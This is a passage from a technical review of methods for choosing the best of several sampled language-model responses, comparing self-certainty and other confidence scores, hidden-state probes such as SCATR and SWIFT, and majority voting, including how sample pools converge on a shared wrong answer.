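Fu and colleagues associate sharp drops in confidence with words such as "wait" and "however", and argue that these passages lead to later errors. But a model may also write "wait" when it is correcting a mistake, so the filter may discard some responses that would have reached the right answer.

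Filtering needs a large pool of responses. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that, with 128 responses per question, DeepConf's scores changed the result of voting only marginally unless the filter kept just 10% of the responses. That leaves about 13 responses for the vote, compared with 51 in the original experiments, which may explain why strict filtering worked less well.

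### Easy questions and correct responses

A confidence score can predict correctness by being higher on questions the model usually gets right, or by being higher for the correct responses to a given question. Only the second helps a selector, because it chooses among responses to the same question.

*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two questions and ten responses to each. On an easy question, nine responses are correct and all ten score 1. On a hard question, one response is correct and all ten score 0. Across the 20 responses, a randomly chosen correct response outscores a randomly chosen wrong one 90% of the time, counting ties as half. Yet the score can't distinguish any two responses to the same question.

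The table shows how well both kinds of prediction work for five reasoning models on two AIME contests and GPQA-Diamond. The single-question columns give the chance that the model is more certain of a correct response than of a wrong one to the same question. The last column compares pairs of questions and gives the chance that the model is more certain, on average, on the question it answers correctly more often. In every column, guessing would score 50%.

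| Model | Self-certainty, same question | Entropy, same question | Self-certainty, between questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 67% | 50% | 75% |
| Qwen3-32B | 64% | 50% | 75% |
| Gemma 4-E4B | 66% | 67% | 78% |
| Gemma 4-26B | 57% | 48% | 73% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 53% | 51% | 66% |
| Average | 62% | 53% | 73% |

Self-certainty was therefore better at identifying easy questions than at identifying correct responses. Part of this gap arose because the comparison between questions included questions that a model always got right or always got wrong. Without them, the average in the last column fell to 66%, and the remaining difference could be due to chance. For GPT-OSS-20B, choosing by either measure was barely better than choosing at random.

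Self-certainty did better than entropy for four of the five models, even though entropy gives the more intuitive ranking in the four-token example. The less likely tokens apparently contain some information about correctness, though most of it is near the top of the list. In a related test, Zhou and colleagues scored responses by the gap between the largest logit and a lower-ranked one. Using the eleventh most likely token instead of the third for the comparison raised the average from 61.4% to 62.5%, and going further down the list made almost no difference.

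Some of the variation in certainty is unrelated to correctness. Digits, mathematical symbols and punctuation had higher self-certainty than ordinary words in every model, with averages of 19.5 for digits and 11.7 for words. A response with more arithmetic can therefore score higher than one that explains the same solution in prose. The later tokens of a multi-token word are also more certain, because the first token largely determines them. Leaving out these later tokens, or the digits, did not reliably improve the ranking.

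Which part of the response is scored matters more. For self-certainty, the last 1,000 tokens gave a slightly better ranking than the whole response, at 62.6% against 61.5%. For the logit gap, the first 1,000 tokens gave 50.0%, so the opening contained no usable information about whether a response was correct, though it did help to identify easy questions.

Zhou and colleagues used this difference, the logit gap, to decide how many responses to draw and how to count their votes. Their program samples until 32 responses have a large enough average gap over the first 1,000 tokens, or until it has drawn 256, so harder questions tend to get more samples. It then applies Borda voting with p = 1, ranking the responses by the gap over their last 500 tokens. This method was 79.5% accurate and used 82% fewer tokens than a plain vote among 256 responses, which was 78.7% accurate. When both methods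 had all 256 responses, Borda voting was one percentage point more accurate.

### Fluency and reasoning

Higher confidence may also reflect fluent or familiar wording more than sound reasoning. *Reasoning or Fluency?* (Kim and Kim, 2026) tested this by damaging the links between sentences before calculating confidence. The study drew ten responses per question from each of three models, on five tests of mathematics, science and logic. It selected responses separately by self-certainty, average log-probability and entropy, then averaged the three accuracies.

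If confidence measured whether each step follows from the last, selection should fail once the evaluating model can't see the earlier steps or sees them in the wrong order. Kim and Kim report an average loss of less than one percentage point. Their main tables show larger losses:

| How they calculated confidence | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the original response | 51.8% | 32.0% | 32.4% |
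| Each sentence without the earlier ones | 50.0% | 29.7% | 32.1% |
| Each sentence without the question either | 49.4% | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| With sentences in random order | 50.1% | 30.1% | 34.6% |
| With a model of 0.5 billion parameters | 46.7% | 28.3% | 30.7% |

The average loss over these twelve comparisons was 1.9 points. The largest loss was for Qwen on GPQA-Diamond, where using the small model to calculate confidence cut accuracy from 52.0% to 32.8%.

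The tables also conflict with other figures in the paper. In the main tables, Qwen gets 36.4% of GSM8K's grade-school problems right. The appendix gives about 96%, which is much more plausible for this model. The text has a third set of averages. By the appendix's figures, selection by self-certainty lost 1.3 points on average when the sentences were in random order and 2.3 points with the small model. These losses are still modest, but both exceed one point.

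How serious such a loss is depends on how much selection had improved accuracy. In the appendix, shuffling the sentences lowered Llama's accuracy on MATH-500 by 6 points, from 52.2% to 46.2%, when self-certainty was used for selection. In Kang and colleagues' experiment, choosing the most certain of eight responses had raised the same model's accuracy on MATH by 5.5 points over taking the first answer. The experiments differ in their details, but the comparison suggests that shuffling can remove most or all of the benefit of selection.

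Qwen showed no such loss on MATH-500, where its accuracy rose from 97.6% to 98.2% after shuffling. But Qwen is almost always right on MATH-500, so the selector's choice matters in few pools. Two further tests have the same limitation because they used only Qwen on MATH-500. In those tests, neither rewording every sentence nor scoring only the beginning of each response changed selection accuracy much. Zhou and colleagues provide better evidence on the beginnings of responses because they used harder questions, and they found the first 1,000 tokens useless for selection.

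The experiments do support the weaker claim that confidence scores depend partly on wording that remains fluent when the argument no longer makes sense. Kim and Kim tried to remove this part by calculating confidence without the question and earlier steps, then subtracting half of that value from the ordinary score. They report a small improvement over self-certainty in the text, but the accompanying table shows slightly lower accuracy on all five tests.

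### Why the results disagree

Researchers use the name self-certainty for different formulas. Kang and colleagues average over the whole vocabulary. Fu and colleagues use the name for the average of Cᵢ, which covers only the k most probable tokens, and Zhou and colleagues use the top 20. The choice of tokens can reverse a ranking. In the four-token example, the full formula scores the near coin flip higher than the distribution with one clear favourite, but using only the top two tokens gives 0.69 for the near coin flip and 2.32 for the other. A developer whose provider returns probabilities for only the most likely tokens can't calculate the full version. Kim and Kim's printed formula lacks the minus sign, so following it literally would select the least certain response. This is probably a misprint, since their results with self-certainty are similar to those with the other measures.

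Results also depend on the baseline. In experiments by Kang and colleagues, self-certainty improved on a single response but not on a vote. The model may matter just as much, since self-certainty ranked responses fairly well for Qwen3-8B but almost at random for GPT-OSS-20B. Shyamal and colleagues also found confidence close to random in their work on SCATR, and self-certainty scored low in Choi and Li's comparison with ModeX.

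Some of the evidence combines responses to different questions. Charts by Kang and colleagues and by Fu and colleagues show that correct responses tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones, but the charts pool all the questions in a test. When Zhou and colleagues pooled responses this way, a correct response had higher self-certainty than a wrong one 80% of the time, but about 99% of the pairs came from different questions. For pairs from the same question, the figure was 58%.

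## Training a probe on the model's hidden states

Confidence scores reduce each next-token distribution to a single number. A small classifier, or probe, trained on the model's hidden states can use much more of what the model computed. But it needs labelled responses, so it is in effect a small reward model built on the generator.

### How a probe works

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Every layer outputs a list of numbers, called a hidden state, which the next layer takes as its input. GPT-OSS-20B, for example, has 24 layers, and each hidden state contains 2,880 numbers. The model computes its logits from the last layer's hidden state. The hidden state at one token can include information from all the earlier tokens, so the state at the end of a response may reflect the whole text.

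A developer trains and uses a probe in four steps:

1. Sample several responses to each of a few hundred problems, and label every response by checking its answer or running tests.
2. Save one or more hidden states from each response.
3. Fit a classifier that predicts the label from the saved numbers.
4. For a new prompt, sample a pool, apply the classifier to each response's hidden states, and return the response with the highest score.

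The simplest classifier is logistic regression. If h is the hidden state, the score is

s = σ(w · h + b)

where w · h multiplies each number in h by its own weight and adds up the results, b is a constant, and σ is the logistic function. Training adjusts the weights so that s is close to 1 for correct responses and close to 0 for wrong ones.

The model produces the hidden states anyway while it writes, so scoring adds almost no computation.

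### SCATR

For SCATR, Shyamal and colleagues take the last token's hidden state from the second-to-last layer and classify it with a network of a few million parameters. Correct and wrong responses are rarely equally common, so the training loss for a response with score s and label y (1 if correct, 0 if wrong) is

−c · y · log s − (1 − y) · log(1 − s)

where c is the number of wrong training responses divided by the number of correct ones. If three quarters of the responses are correct, c is 1/3, which gives the two groups the same total weight.

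Shyamal and colleagues trained each probe on one dataset and tested it on another of the same kind, with 16 samples per problem. The table gives the accuracy of the selected responses on two mathematics tests and on 1,000 programming problems from the KodCode dataset. The confidence column shows the best of several scores based on token probabilities, picked separately for each row, which slightly favours those scores. The process reward model has 1.5 billion parameters.

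| Model and test | Confidence | SCATR | Process reward model | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, AIME | 93.3% | 89.8% | 92.2% | 97.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, MATH-500 | 94.6% | 95.0% | 95.5% | 97.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, KodCode | 83.8% | 86.8% | 82.5% | 94.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, AIME | 52.2% | 48.9% | 41.1% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH-500 | 88.1% | 88.3% | 87.3% | 94.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, KodCode | 61.3% | 67.1% | 64.5% | 90.8% |
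| Qwen3-30B, AIME | 33.3% | 42.4% | 37.8% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3-30B, MATH-500 | 85.0% | 91.3% | 88.9% | 93.2% |
| Qwen3-30B, KodCode | 87.0% | 88.2% | 84.6% | 93.7% |
| OLMo-2-7B, KodCode | 27.0% | 33.1% | 29.3% | 66.7% |

Across 14 comparisons, including four more on HumanEval, SCATR beat the confidence scores in 12 and the process reward model in 11. Both losses to the confidence scores were on AIME, where a three-point difference is only one or two problems. The gains on programming problems matter most in practice, because voting doesn't work there.

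The probe's largest gains over confidence, 9.1 and 6.3 points, were with Qwen3-30B on the two mathematics tests. Strangely, this model had lower oracle accuracy on both tests than the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B, possibly because many of its responses ran out of tokens or ended in the wrong format. The probe could easily detect from the last token's hidden state whether a response had finished, so part of the gain may come from avoiding unfinished responses rather than recognising good reasoning.

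Scoring took at most 0.3 milliseconds with SCATR, compared with 25 to 189 milliseconds with the process reward model. Even 189 milliseconds is short compared with the time a model usually needs to write a long solution, so the savings in memory and training data may be more useful. In a separate test on responses from Qwen2.5-14B, the probe was trained on 1,000 examples and the process reward model on 114,000. The probe scored 80.4% on MATH-500 and the process reward model 79.2%, but a 7-billion-parameter version of the reward model reached 85.7%.

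For mathematics, Shyamal and colleagues also added up the probe's scores for responses with the same final answer and returned the answer with the highest total. This beat picking the highest-scoring response in all six comparisons, by 0.3 to 6.3 points. Their tables don't include the accuracy of a plain vote, so the improvement may come mostly from counting answers.

Probes transferred well between similar datasets. In 11 of 12 cases, training on a different dataset gave results within 2.2 points of training on half of the test's own problems and testing on the other half. Adding mathematics problems to the training data for a programming probe changed its accuracy by at most 0.6 points.

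The number of training problems mattered more. For GPT-OSS-20B, a probe trained on all 164 HumanEval problems scored 86.8% on KodCode, but one trained on a tenth of them scored 78.8%, below the best confidence score. Training on a tenth of KodCode, or 100 problems, worked nearly as well as training on the full set.

Shyamal and colleagues also fine-tuned the generator to read the last part of a response and predict whether it was correct. The fine-tuned generator was more accurate than the probe in six of ten comparisons and less accurate in four. Fine-tuning took 6 to 206 minutes, while every probe trained in less than seven. The probe's main advantage here is therefore that it trains quickly.

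Larger pools improved SCATR's results on programming problems, but on some mathematics tasks accuracy levelled off or fell as the pool grew, especially with weaker models. Much the same happened with Cobbe and colleagues' verifier.

### Scoring every token

SCATR depends on a single token to represent the whole response. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, instead score every token with a method they call SWIFT. At each position t, they join the hidden states from all layers into one long list hₜ and compute a reward rₜ and a weight gₜ:

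rₜ = w · hₜ + b

gₜ = σ(v · hₜ + d)

Training sets both lists of weights, w and v, and the constants b and d. The score of the response is the weighted average of the token rewards:

R = Σₜ gₜ rₜ / Σₜ gₜ

Suppose a response has three tokens with rewards 2, −1 and 0.5 and weights 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5. Its score is (1.8 − 0.1 + 0.25) / 1.5 = 1.3, compared with 0.5 for a plain average. The weights let a few informative tokens determine most of the score. For Llama-3.1-8B, the method has about 270,000 parameters.

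Guo and colleagues trained a separate probe for each model and dataset, using eight responses to each of 6,000 questions, and tested it on 500 questions from the same dataset. They compared it with six public reward models of about 7 to 13 billion parameters. They also fine-tuned one of these reward models on the same datasets and the same sampled responses, which is a fairer comparison. The table shows results averaged over three small models and pools of 4, 16 and 64 responses.

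| Test | Best public reward model | Fine-tuned reward model | SWIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 52.9% | 51.1% | 57.5% |
| GSM8K | 85.4% | 88.4% | 89.0% |
| AQuA-RAT (multiple-choice algebra) | 70.2% | 67.9% | 72.8% |
| Code comprehension | 62.4% | 63.7% | 71.7% |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 73.8% | 77.8% | 80.8% |

SWIFT beat the fine-tuned reward model on all five tests, though by less than a point on GSM8K. With Llama-3.1-8B, using four layers instead of all 33 lowered average accuracy on the three mathematics tests only from 74.6% to 74.5%. A version trained only on the model's logits averaged 52.8% on MATH, about the same as the best public reward model and 4.7 points below the full method.

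The tables leave out voting, the obvious competitor on questions with short answers. SWIFT scored 62.6% on MATH and 90.6% on GSM8K with 64 samples from Llama-3.1-8B. A plain vote among 64 samples from the same model scored 63.4% and 91.0% in Kang and colleagues' self-certainty experiments. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different temperatures and may have used different questions. Still, it suggests that SWIFT could beat these reward models without beating a vote.

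In examples that Guo and colleagues examined, the tokens with the highest or lowest weighted rewards included numbers, mathematical symbols, the words "answer" and "boxed", and the marker that ends the model's turn. Numbers and symbols may relate to the reasoning, but the other tokens appear when a response finishes in the expected format. SWIFT may therefore also benefit from avoiding unfinished responses.

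### A near tie with voting

Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared a probe with voting in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*. They trained a logistic-regression probe for each of two reasoning models, using responses to about 10,000 trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset. Each probe uses the hidden state just before the model states its final answer. They then drew 32 samples for each of 1,000 new questions from TriviaQA and three other sets of factual questions.

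| Model and test | Probe | Vote | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, TriviaQA | 77.8% | 77.1% | 87.9% |
| Qwen3-14B, EntityQuestions | 31.5% | 30.6% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-14B, NQ-open | 45.8% | 49.2% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3-14B, SimpleQA | 7.4% | 7.7% | 24.6% |
| Ministral-3-8B, TriviaQA | 71.7% | 72.8% | 84.4% |
| Ministral-3-8B, EntityQuestions | 23.1% | 23.7% | 36.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B, NQ-open | 40.6% | 40.5% | 63.1% |
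| Ministral-3-8B, SimpleQA | 7.2% | 7.8% | 26.2% |

Voting was ahead in five of the eight comparisons. The gap was about one point or less in all but one, Qwen on NQ-open, where voting led by 3.4 points. Both selectors stayed far below the oracle. Changing the layer made little difference. For Qwen on TriviaQA, the probe's selection accuracy stayed between 74.8% and 77.8% across all 40 layers.

Yet the same probe does very well on the usual measure, which pools responses to different questions. On TriviaQA, it scored a randomly chosen correct response from Qwen above a randomly chosen wrong one 95% of the time, but only 74% of the time when both responses were to the same question. Across all four datasets, the same-question figure was 65% for Qwen and 64% for Ministral. Counting how often each answer occurred gave 64% and 67%.

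The formula for the probe helps explain the difference. Suppose the hidden state of a response is the sum of a part q that is the same for every response to the question and a part r that is specific to the response. The score then depends on

w · q + w · r + b

Training can reduce the loss through either w · q or w · r. If the model knows a lot about football and little about opera, the probe can learn to give high scores to all responses about football. That improves its predictions across questions, but it doesn't help the selector choose between responses to the same question. Only w · r affects that choice, because w · q is the same for every response in a pool. Self-certainty has a similar weakness.

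A probe like this is still useful for deciding whether to trust the model at all. On TriviaQA, its scores differed from the actual share of correct answers by 1.5 percentage points on average, compared with 17.8 points for the confidence that Qwen stated in words. Xi and colleagues therefore use the probe to train models to state their confidence more accurately, and advise against using it as a selector. A probe can also score wrong answers too highly. In a multiple-choice test, Qwen gave some wrong answers however the options were ordered, and a probe trained for that test gave those answers an average score of 0.67.

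### Selecting without the hidden states

Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, tested whether a selector needs the hidden states. The study used Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that is looped, meaning it runs the same 48 layers several times for each token. The questions were synthetic logic puzzles, with four sampled responses each.

On 39 questions with both correct and incorrect responses, the probe picked a correct response 34 times, compared with 23 expected by chance. A second selector used only surface features: the length of the response, a length ratio, whether the response had a final-answer line, and whether it had hit the token limit. It picked a correct response 35 times. For 34 of the 39 questions, at least one response had no usable answer, and for 26 of those, avoiding such responses guaranteed a correct choice.

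Kirin then built a second set of pools in which all four responses had a usable answer. On the 32 questions with both correct and incorrect responses, the probe chose correctly 27 times and the surface-feature selector 24 times. Random choice would average 20.7. The probe contains information about correctness, but its lead of three questions over the surface-feature selector could easily be luck. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 6 percentage points in favour of surface features to 25 in favour of the probe.

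A further experiment used only the first 48 tokens of each response, before the model had stated an answer. Each pair contained one correct and one wrong response to the same question, and the probe gave the correct one a higher score in 74% of 73 pairs. A baseline using token probabilities and facts about the question reached only 52%, but a simple classifier based on word frequencies in the question and the same 48 tokens reached 75%. The useful information was therefore also in the visible text. On GSM8K, the probe was right for only 53% of 253 pairs, which is consistent with guessing.

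Kirin also tried using a probe to save computation by starting six responses and dropping four after 80 tokens. This solved 45.6% of 180 harder puzzles, compared with 40.6% when the model finished three responses and the same probe chose among them. The difference could be due to chance, and dropping responses early would have used slightly more tokens.

### What hidden states add to other signals

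In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) measured how much adding hidden states improves a classifier's predictions. Their baseline classifier already used the answer, its length and format, the text of the response, token probabilities, agreement among samples, and the prompt. They tested small Qwen and Llama models on two cybersecurity tasks: recalling the official identifiers of attack techniques and software weaknesses, and answering multiple-choice questions.

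The table gives the chance that each classifier ranks a random correct response and a random wrong one in the right order.

| Task and model | Hidden states alone | Baseline | Baseline with hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers, Qwen | 94.38% | 98.89% | 99.05% |
| Identifiers, Llama | 91.48% | 97.12% | 97.52% |
| Multiple choice, Qwen | 82.92% | 81.98% | 84.87% |
| Multiple choice, Llama | 79.16% | 74.65% | 80.61% |

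Used alone, hidden states did best in the identifier task, but they also added least to the baseline there. For Qwen, a classifier that used only the identifiers in the response was right 98% of the time. In the multiple-choice task, hidden states added 2.9 points for Qwen and 6.0 for Llama over a baseline that included the text of the chosen option but not the model's full response. Llama often explained its choice, and adding that explanation to the baseline reduced Llama's gain from hidden states to 3.9 points.

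These results show that hidden states can contain information that the other signals miss, but not how much it would help a selector. Each multiple-choice question contributed only one response, so the gain could come entirely from recognising questions that the model tends to get wrong.

### Controls for a probe study

Since a probe learns from labels, researchers should compare it with other selectors trained on the same labels. One should use only surface features, such as length and whether the response contains an answer, and another should take the response's text as input. Where different responses can give the same answer, a comparison with a plain vote over the same pool is also essential. These comparisons matter more than beating a confidence score or a public reward model, because neither was trained on the same model's responses to the kind of question in the test.

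Ranking accuracy should also be measured on pairs of responses to the same question, and the training and test sets must not share questions. Kirin found that an earlier paper on the same model reported inflated results because its training and test sets contained material built from the same source items.

Token limits can affect the labels as well as the pool of responses. When Kirin capped GSM8K responses at 224 tokens, 61% of the answers counted as correct. With a cap of 448, 94% of the usable answers were correct. Many of the responses originally labeled "wrong" had therefore been cut off, and a probe trained on those labels would learn to detect truncation. Researchers should allow enough tokens for responses to finish and report results for pools in which every response has a usable answer.

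Training a probe on randomly shuffled labels is a further check, because that probe should do no better than chance. In another of Kirin's experiments, such probes picked the best candidate 33% to 42% of the time when chance was 28%, and Kirin could not find the reason. A real probe that scored 40% there would have looked successful if compared only with the calculated chance rate.

None of the four selection experiments reports results for both a vote and a surface-feature selector on the same pool. For programming problems, where voting is rarely possible, the most useful missing test is to run a surface-feature selector on the pools Shyamal and colleagues used.

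## When the samples agree on a wrong answer

A sample pool has a wrong consensus when its most frequent answer is wrong. Voting always returns that answer, and USC and MBR decoding usually do too.

### Independent samples with the same misconception

The samples are statistically independent because the model generates each one without access to the others. But they all come from the same weights and prompt, and therefore from the same distribution over answers, so a misconception learned in training can affect every sample. Drawing more samples gives a more precise estimate of that distribution but doesn't correct the misconception. By contrast, the members of a jury have learned from different sources, so some of their mistakes cancel out.

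Suppose the correct answer has probability 0.3 and one wrong answer has probability 0.4. The remaining 0.3 is scattered over so many other answers that none of them can win. The gap Δ is then −0.1. Each sample raises the correct answer's lead over its rival by one with probability 0.3 and lowers it by one with probability 0.4. After N samples the lead averages −0.1N, with a standard deviation of about 0.83√N, so the chance that the vote is right is roughly

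Φ(−0.1N / 0.83√N) = Φ(−0.12√N)

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z.

| Samples | Vote is right | Pool contains a correct response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 10 | 35% | 97% |
| 25 | 27% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 11% | over 99.9% |
| 400 | 0.8% | over 99.9% |

Voting over ten samples does slightly better than taking one because the correct answer easily outvotes the scattered wrong answers. With more than ten samples, the most common wrong answer's lead over the correct one grows faster than the random variation in the vote, and the vote almost always fails.

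In this example the winner gets only about 40% of the votes, which is at least a sign to the developer that the answer is uncertain. That sign disappears when the distribution is more lopsided. If a wrong answer has probability 0.95, there is a 66% chance that eight samples will all give it.

### Easy and hard questions in one test

In *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) use a simple case with two possible answers per question to work out how a mix of easy and hard questions makes average accuracy peak and then fall. A share α of the questions are easy, meaning that each sample is correct with probability p₁ above 1/2. The rest are hard, and each sample is correct with probability p₂ below 1/2. The table uses α = 0.6, p₁ = 0.85 and p₂ = 0.4.

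| Votes | Easy questions | Hard questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0% | 40.0% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 97.3% | 31.7% | 71.1% |
| 25 | 100.0% | 15.4% | 66.2% |
| 101 | 100.0% | 2.0% | 60.8% |

Going from K to K + 2 votes, with K odd and M = (K + 1)/2, changes the average by an amount proportional to

α(2p₁ − 1)[p₁(1 − p₁)]ᴹ − (1 − α)(1 − 2p₂)[p₂(1 − p₂)]ᴹ

The first term is the gain on easy questions and the second is the loss on hard ones. Both shrink as M grows, but the loss shrinks more slowly because its probability, 0.4, is closer to 1/2 than the gain's, 0.85, so the loss eventually exceeds the gain. Accuracy peaks at five votes, and with 25 it is lower than with one. The conditions in the paper's printed theorem appear to contain a reversed inequality, since they predict a steady rise in accuracy for these numbers.

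Chen, Davis and colleagues found the same rise and fall when they increased the number of GPT-3.5 calls from 2 to 1,000 on 500 fact-checking questions with four possible verdicts. On one of the hard claims, the model gave the correct verdict 34% of the time and a particular wrong one 56% of the time.

A developer with labelled questions can estimate the danger without drawing many samples. For yes-or-no decisions, *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) derives upper and lower limits on voting accuracy from two responses per question, which are enough to estimate the average accuracy and how much it varies between questions.

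### Hard science questions

Average accuracy can also hide losses on individual questions. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 responses to each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond from two small models. For each question, the study compared the expected accuracy of one sample with that of a vote among 64.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one sample | 34.2% | 27.3% |
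| Accuracy of a vote among 64 | 36.9% | 31.3% |
| Questions on which voting lowered accuracy | 56.6% | 65.7% |
| Largest loss on one question | 47 points | 46 points |
| Largest gain on one question | 66 points | 70 points |

Voting lowered accuracy on most questions but raised average accuracy, because the typical loss was smaller than the typical gain. When the samples agree on a wrong answer, voting can lower accuracy by at most the accuracy of a single sample, which is usually low on such questions.

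The share of harmed questions is less alarming than it sounds because it mostly reflects how hard the test was for these models. Qwen's vote was wrong on about 63% of the questions, and voting lowers accuracy on nearly every question where the vote is wrong but the model sometimes answers correctly. Llama's accuracy was barely above the 25% expected from guessing. A developer who had to use one rule for every question would still do better to vote.

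Knowing which questions to vote on would raise accuracy much more. Qwen would have scored 48.6% if the answer key had been used to choose the best number of samples for each question, though Bahuguna estimates that four to five points of this come from choosing and scoring with the same samples. Bahuguna tried to identify those questions from agreement alone. The method drew eight samples, returned the leading answer if at least 75% agreed, and otherwise voted among 64. It scored 36.8%, no better than always voting. When at least 75% of all the samples agreed, the leading answer was right 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama.

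### How often a unanimous answer is wrong

Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, measured complete agreement on medical multiple-choice tests. Their system draws eight answers, each with written reasons. If the first eight agree, it stops. If they differ, it searches medical texts for evidence about the disagreement, adds what it finds to the prompt and draws eight more, for up to eight rounds. The table gives the results with Qwen3-8B.

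| Test | Questions with eight matching answers at once | Share of those answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 59% | 13.4% |
| MMLU-Pro, medicine | 59% | 17.7% |
| MedMCQA | 55% | 22.3% |
| MedXpertQA | 29% | 79.0% |

On the expert-level questions in MedXpertQA, the system did little better than guessing, yet its first eight answers still matched on more than a quarter of them. The reliability of a unanimous answer depends on how accurate the model is in the subject, which can't be judged from the votes alone. On MedQA, a model trained for medical reasoning was wrong in only 6.2% of its unanimous answers.

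Agreement reached in later rounds was less reliable. On MedQA, the error rate rose from 13.4% for immediate agreement to 58.2% for questions settled in the fourth round. The questions settled late are harder, but the prompt may also contribute to the errors. In later rounds, it includes the model's earlier answers and an instruction to respond "towards lower entropy", which amounts to an instruction to agree.

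Larger models don't necessarily make fewer unanimous errors. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) define a self-consistent error as a wrong answer that the model gives at temperature zero and repeats, though not always in the same words, in all 15 further samples. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on science and trivia questions. Errors that varied between samples became much rarer as the models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. Resampling therefore misses a larger share of a larger model's errors. They sampled at a fairly low temperature, T = 0.5, and a higher one would probably have reduced the agreement somewhat.

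*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyses GPT-4.1 responses collected by 53 people on a graduate course, who each wrote their own prompts and drew 50 samples per question. On GPQA Diamond, at least 80% of the samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the leading answer was wrong in 48% of those. This error rate is probably too high. In a follow-up on 48 of the questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6's leading answer was right only 63% of the time, while Sedoc and colleagues measured 83.3% on the full test for the same model with voting. Ding also notes that some questions seem to be ambiguous or to have the wrong answer in the key, so a correct consensus would be counted as an error.

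### What produces the agreement

If samples are rolls of a loaded die, it should be possible to predict how strongly they agree from each question's distribution of answers. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tested this with an agreement index. Let p be the accuracy of a single sample and C the number of possible answers. The index is

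Γ = (average vote share of the winner when the winner is wrong) / d, where d = (1 − p)/(C − 1)

The denominator d is the share of votes that each wrong option would get if the wrong votes were spread evenly. In Ding's data for GPT-4.1 on GPQA Diamond, p is 0.474 and C is 4, so d is 0.175. The index was 4.94, so a wrong winner had 87% of the votes on average.

Zhang and colleagues compared the index with simulations, or null models, in which every vote is drawn independently:

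- **Even spread.** Each question keeps its observed difficulty, but wrong votes fall evenly on the wrong options. A wrong winner then gets only about 38% of the votes.
- **Preferences for each question.** Each wrong option is as popular as it was in other runs on the same question. A wrong winner gets about 79%.
- **Preferences that change between runs.** The popularity of each wrong option also varies from one run to the next.

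Across GPT-4.1 and its two smaller versions, the simulation with fixed preferences for each question reproduced 81% to 93% of the observed index on GPQA Diamond but only 59% to 78% on AIME, where answers are whole numbers. Letting preferences change between runs made the simulation overshoot the observed index on AIME by 40% to 110%.

Zhang and colleagues then collected their own samples from five open Qwen and Gemma models, using one fixed prompt and four runs of 32 samples per question. For these samples, the fixed preferences reproduced the whole index on both tests. With a fixed prompt, these models' samples therefore behaved much like independent rolls of a loaded die, and their agreement can be explained without any further dependence between them.

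The shortfall with GPT-4.1 may come from the different prompts in Ding's data. If one wording leads 90% of samples to one wrong answer and another wording leads 90% to a different one, each run has 90% agreement, but the average preference for each answer is only 45%. The two sets of experiments differ in both models and prompts, so they can't confirm this explanation. The analysis also doesn't explain why a model prefers a particular wrong answer.

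Reasoning makes the preferences more lopsided. Althoubi calculated the chance that two wrong responses to the same question give the same answer:

Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

where n is the number of wrong responses and nₐ is the number that gave wrong answer a. Turning on the reasoning mode of Qwen3-8B raised this chance from 38% to 51% on MATH-500 and from 65% to 77% on GPQA Diamond. It rose in all ten comparisons, covering two model sizes and five tests. It also rose in all nine comparisons that had enough data when Althoubi looked only at questions that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes. One plausible reason is that reasoning removes careless slips, which scatter, and leaves misunderstandings, which don't.

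### Declining to answer

A system can decline to answer when it detects that the consensus is probably wrong, but a threshold on agreement can't detect a wrong answer that every sample shares. Tan and colleagues tested detectors that use other signals. The table shows the chance that each detector rates a correct answer above a wrong one, for Llama-3.1-8B on science questions.

| Detector | Errors that vary between samples | Self-consistent errors |
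|---|---|---|
| Differences in meaning among samples | 88% | 46% |
| Token probabilities | 82% | 63% |
| The model's own true-or-false verdict | 76% | 63% |
| Hidden-state probe | 92% | 79% |
| Probes on this model and a second one | 94% | 87% |

The first detector was bound to fail because, by definition, the sampled answers in a self-consistent error don't differ in meaning. The probe was the best detector that used only one model, but when Tan and colleagues trained it on trivia instead of science questions, its score on self-consistent errors fell from 79% to 73%. Adding a second model helped, although different models also share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) estimate in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that ten judges built from five models carried about as much information as 3.5 independent ones.

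Weighting votes by confidence is a poor way to recover a correct minority answer. Althoubi tried seven weighting methods on eight models and five tests, and none of the 280 combinations reliably beat a plain vote. The weighted and plain votes gave the same answer 98.5% of the time, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. Bahuguna's measurements suggest why. Within a question, correct samples were no more confident than wrong ones, and when a Qwen sample disagreed with the majority, the model typically still assigned its chosen letter a probability hundreds of millions of times higher than that of any other option.

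### Challenging the consensus with evidence

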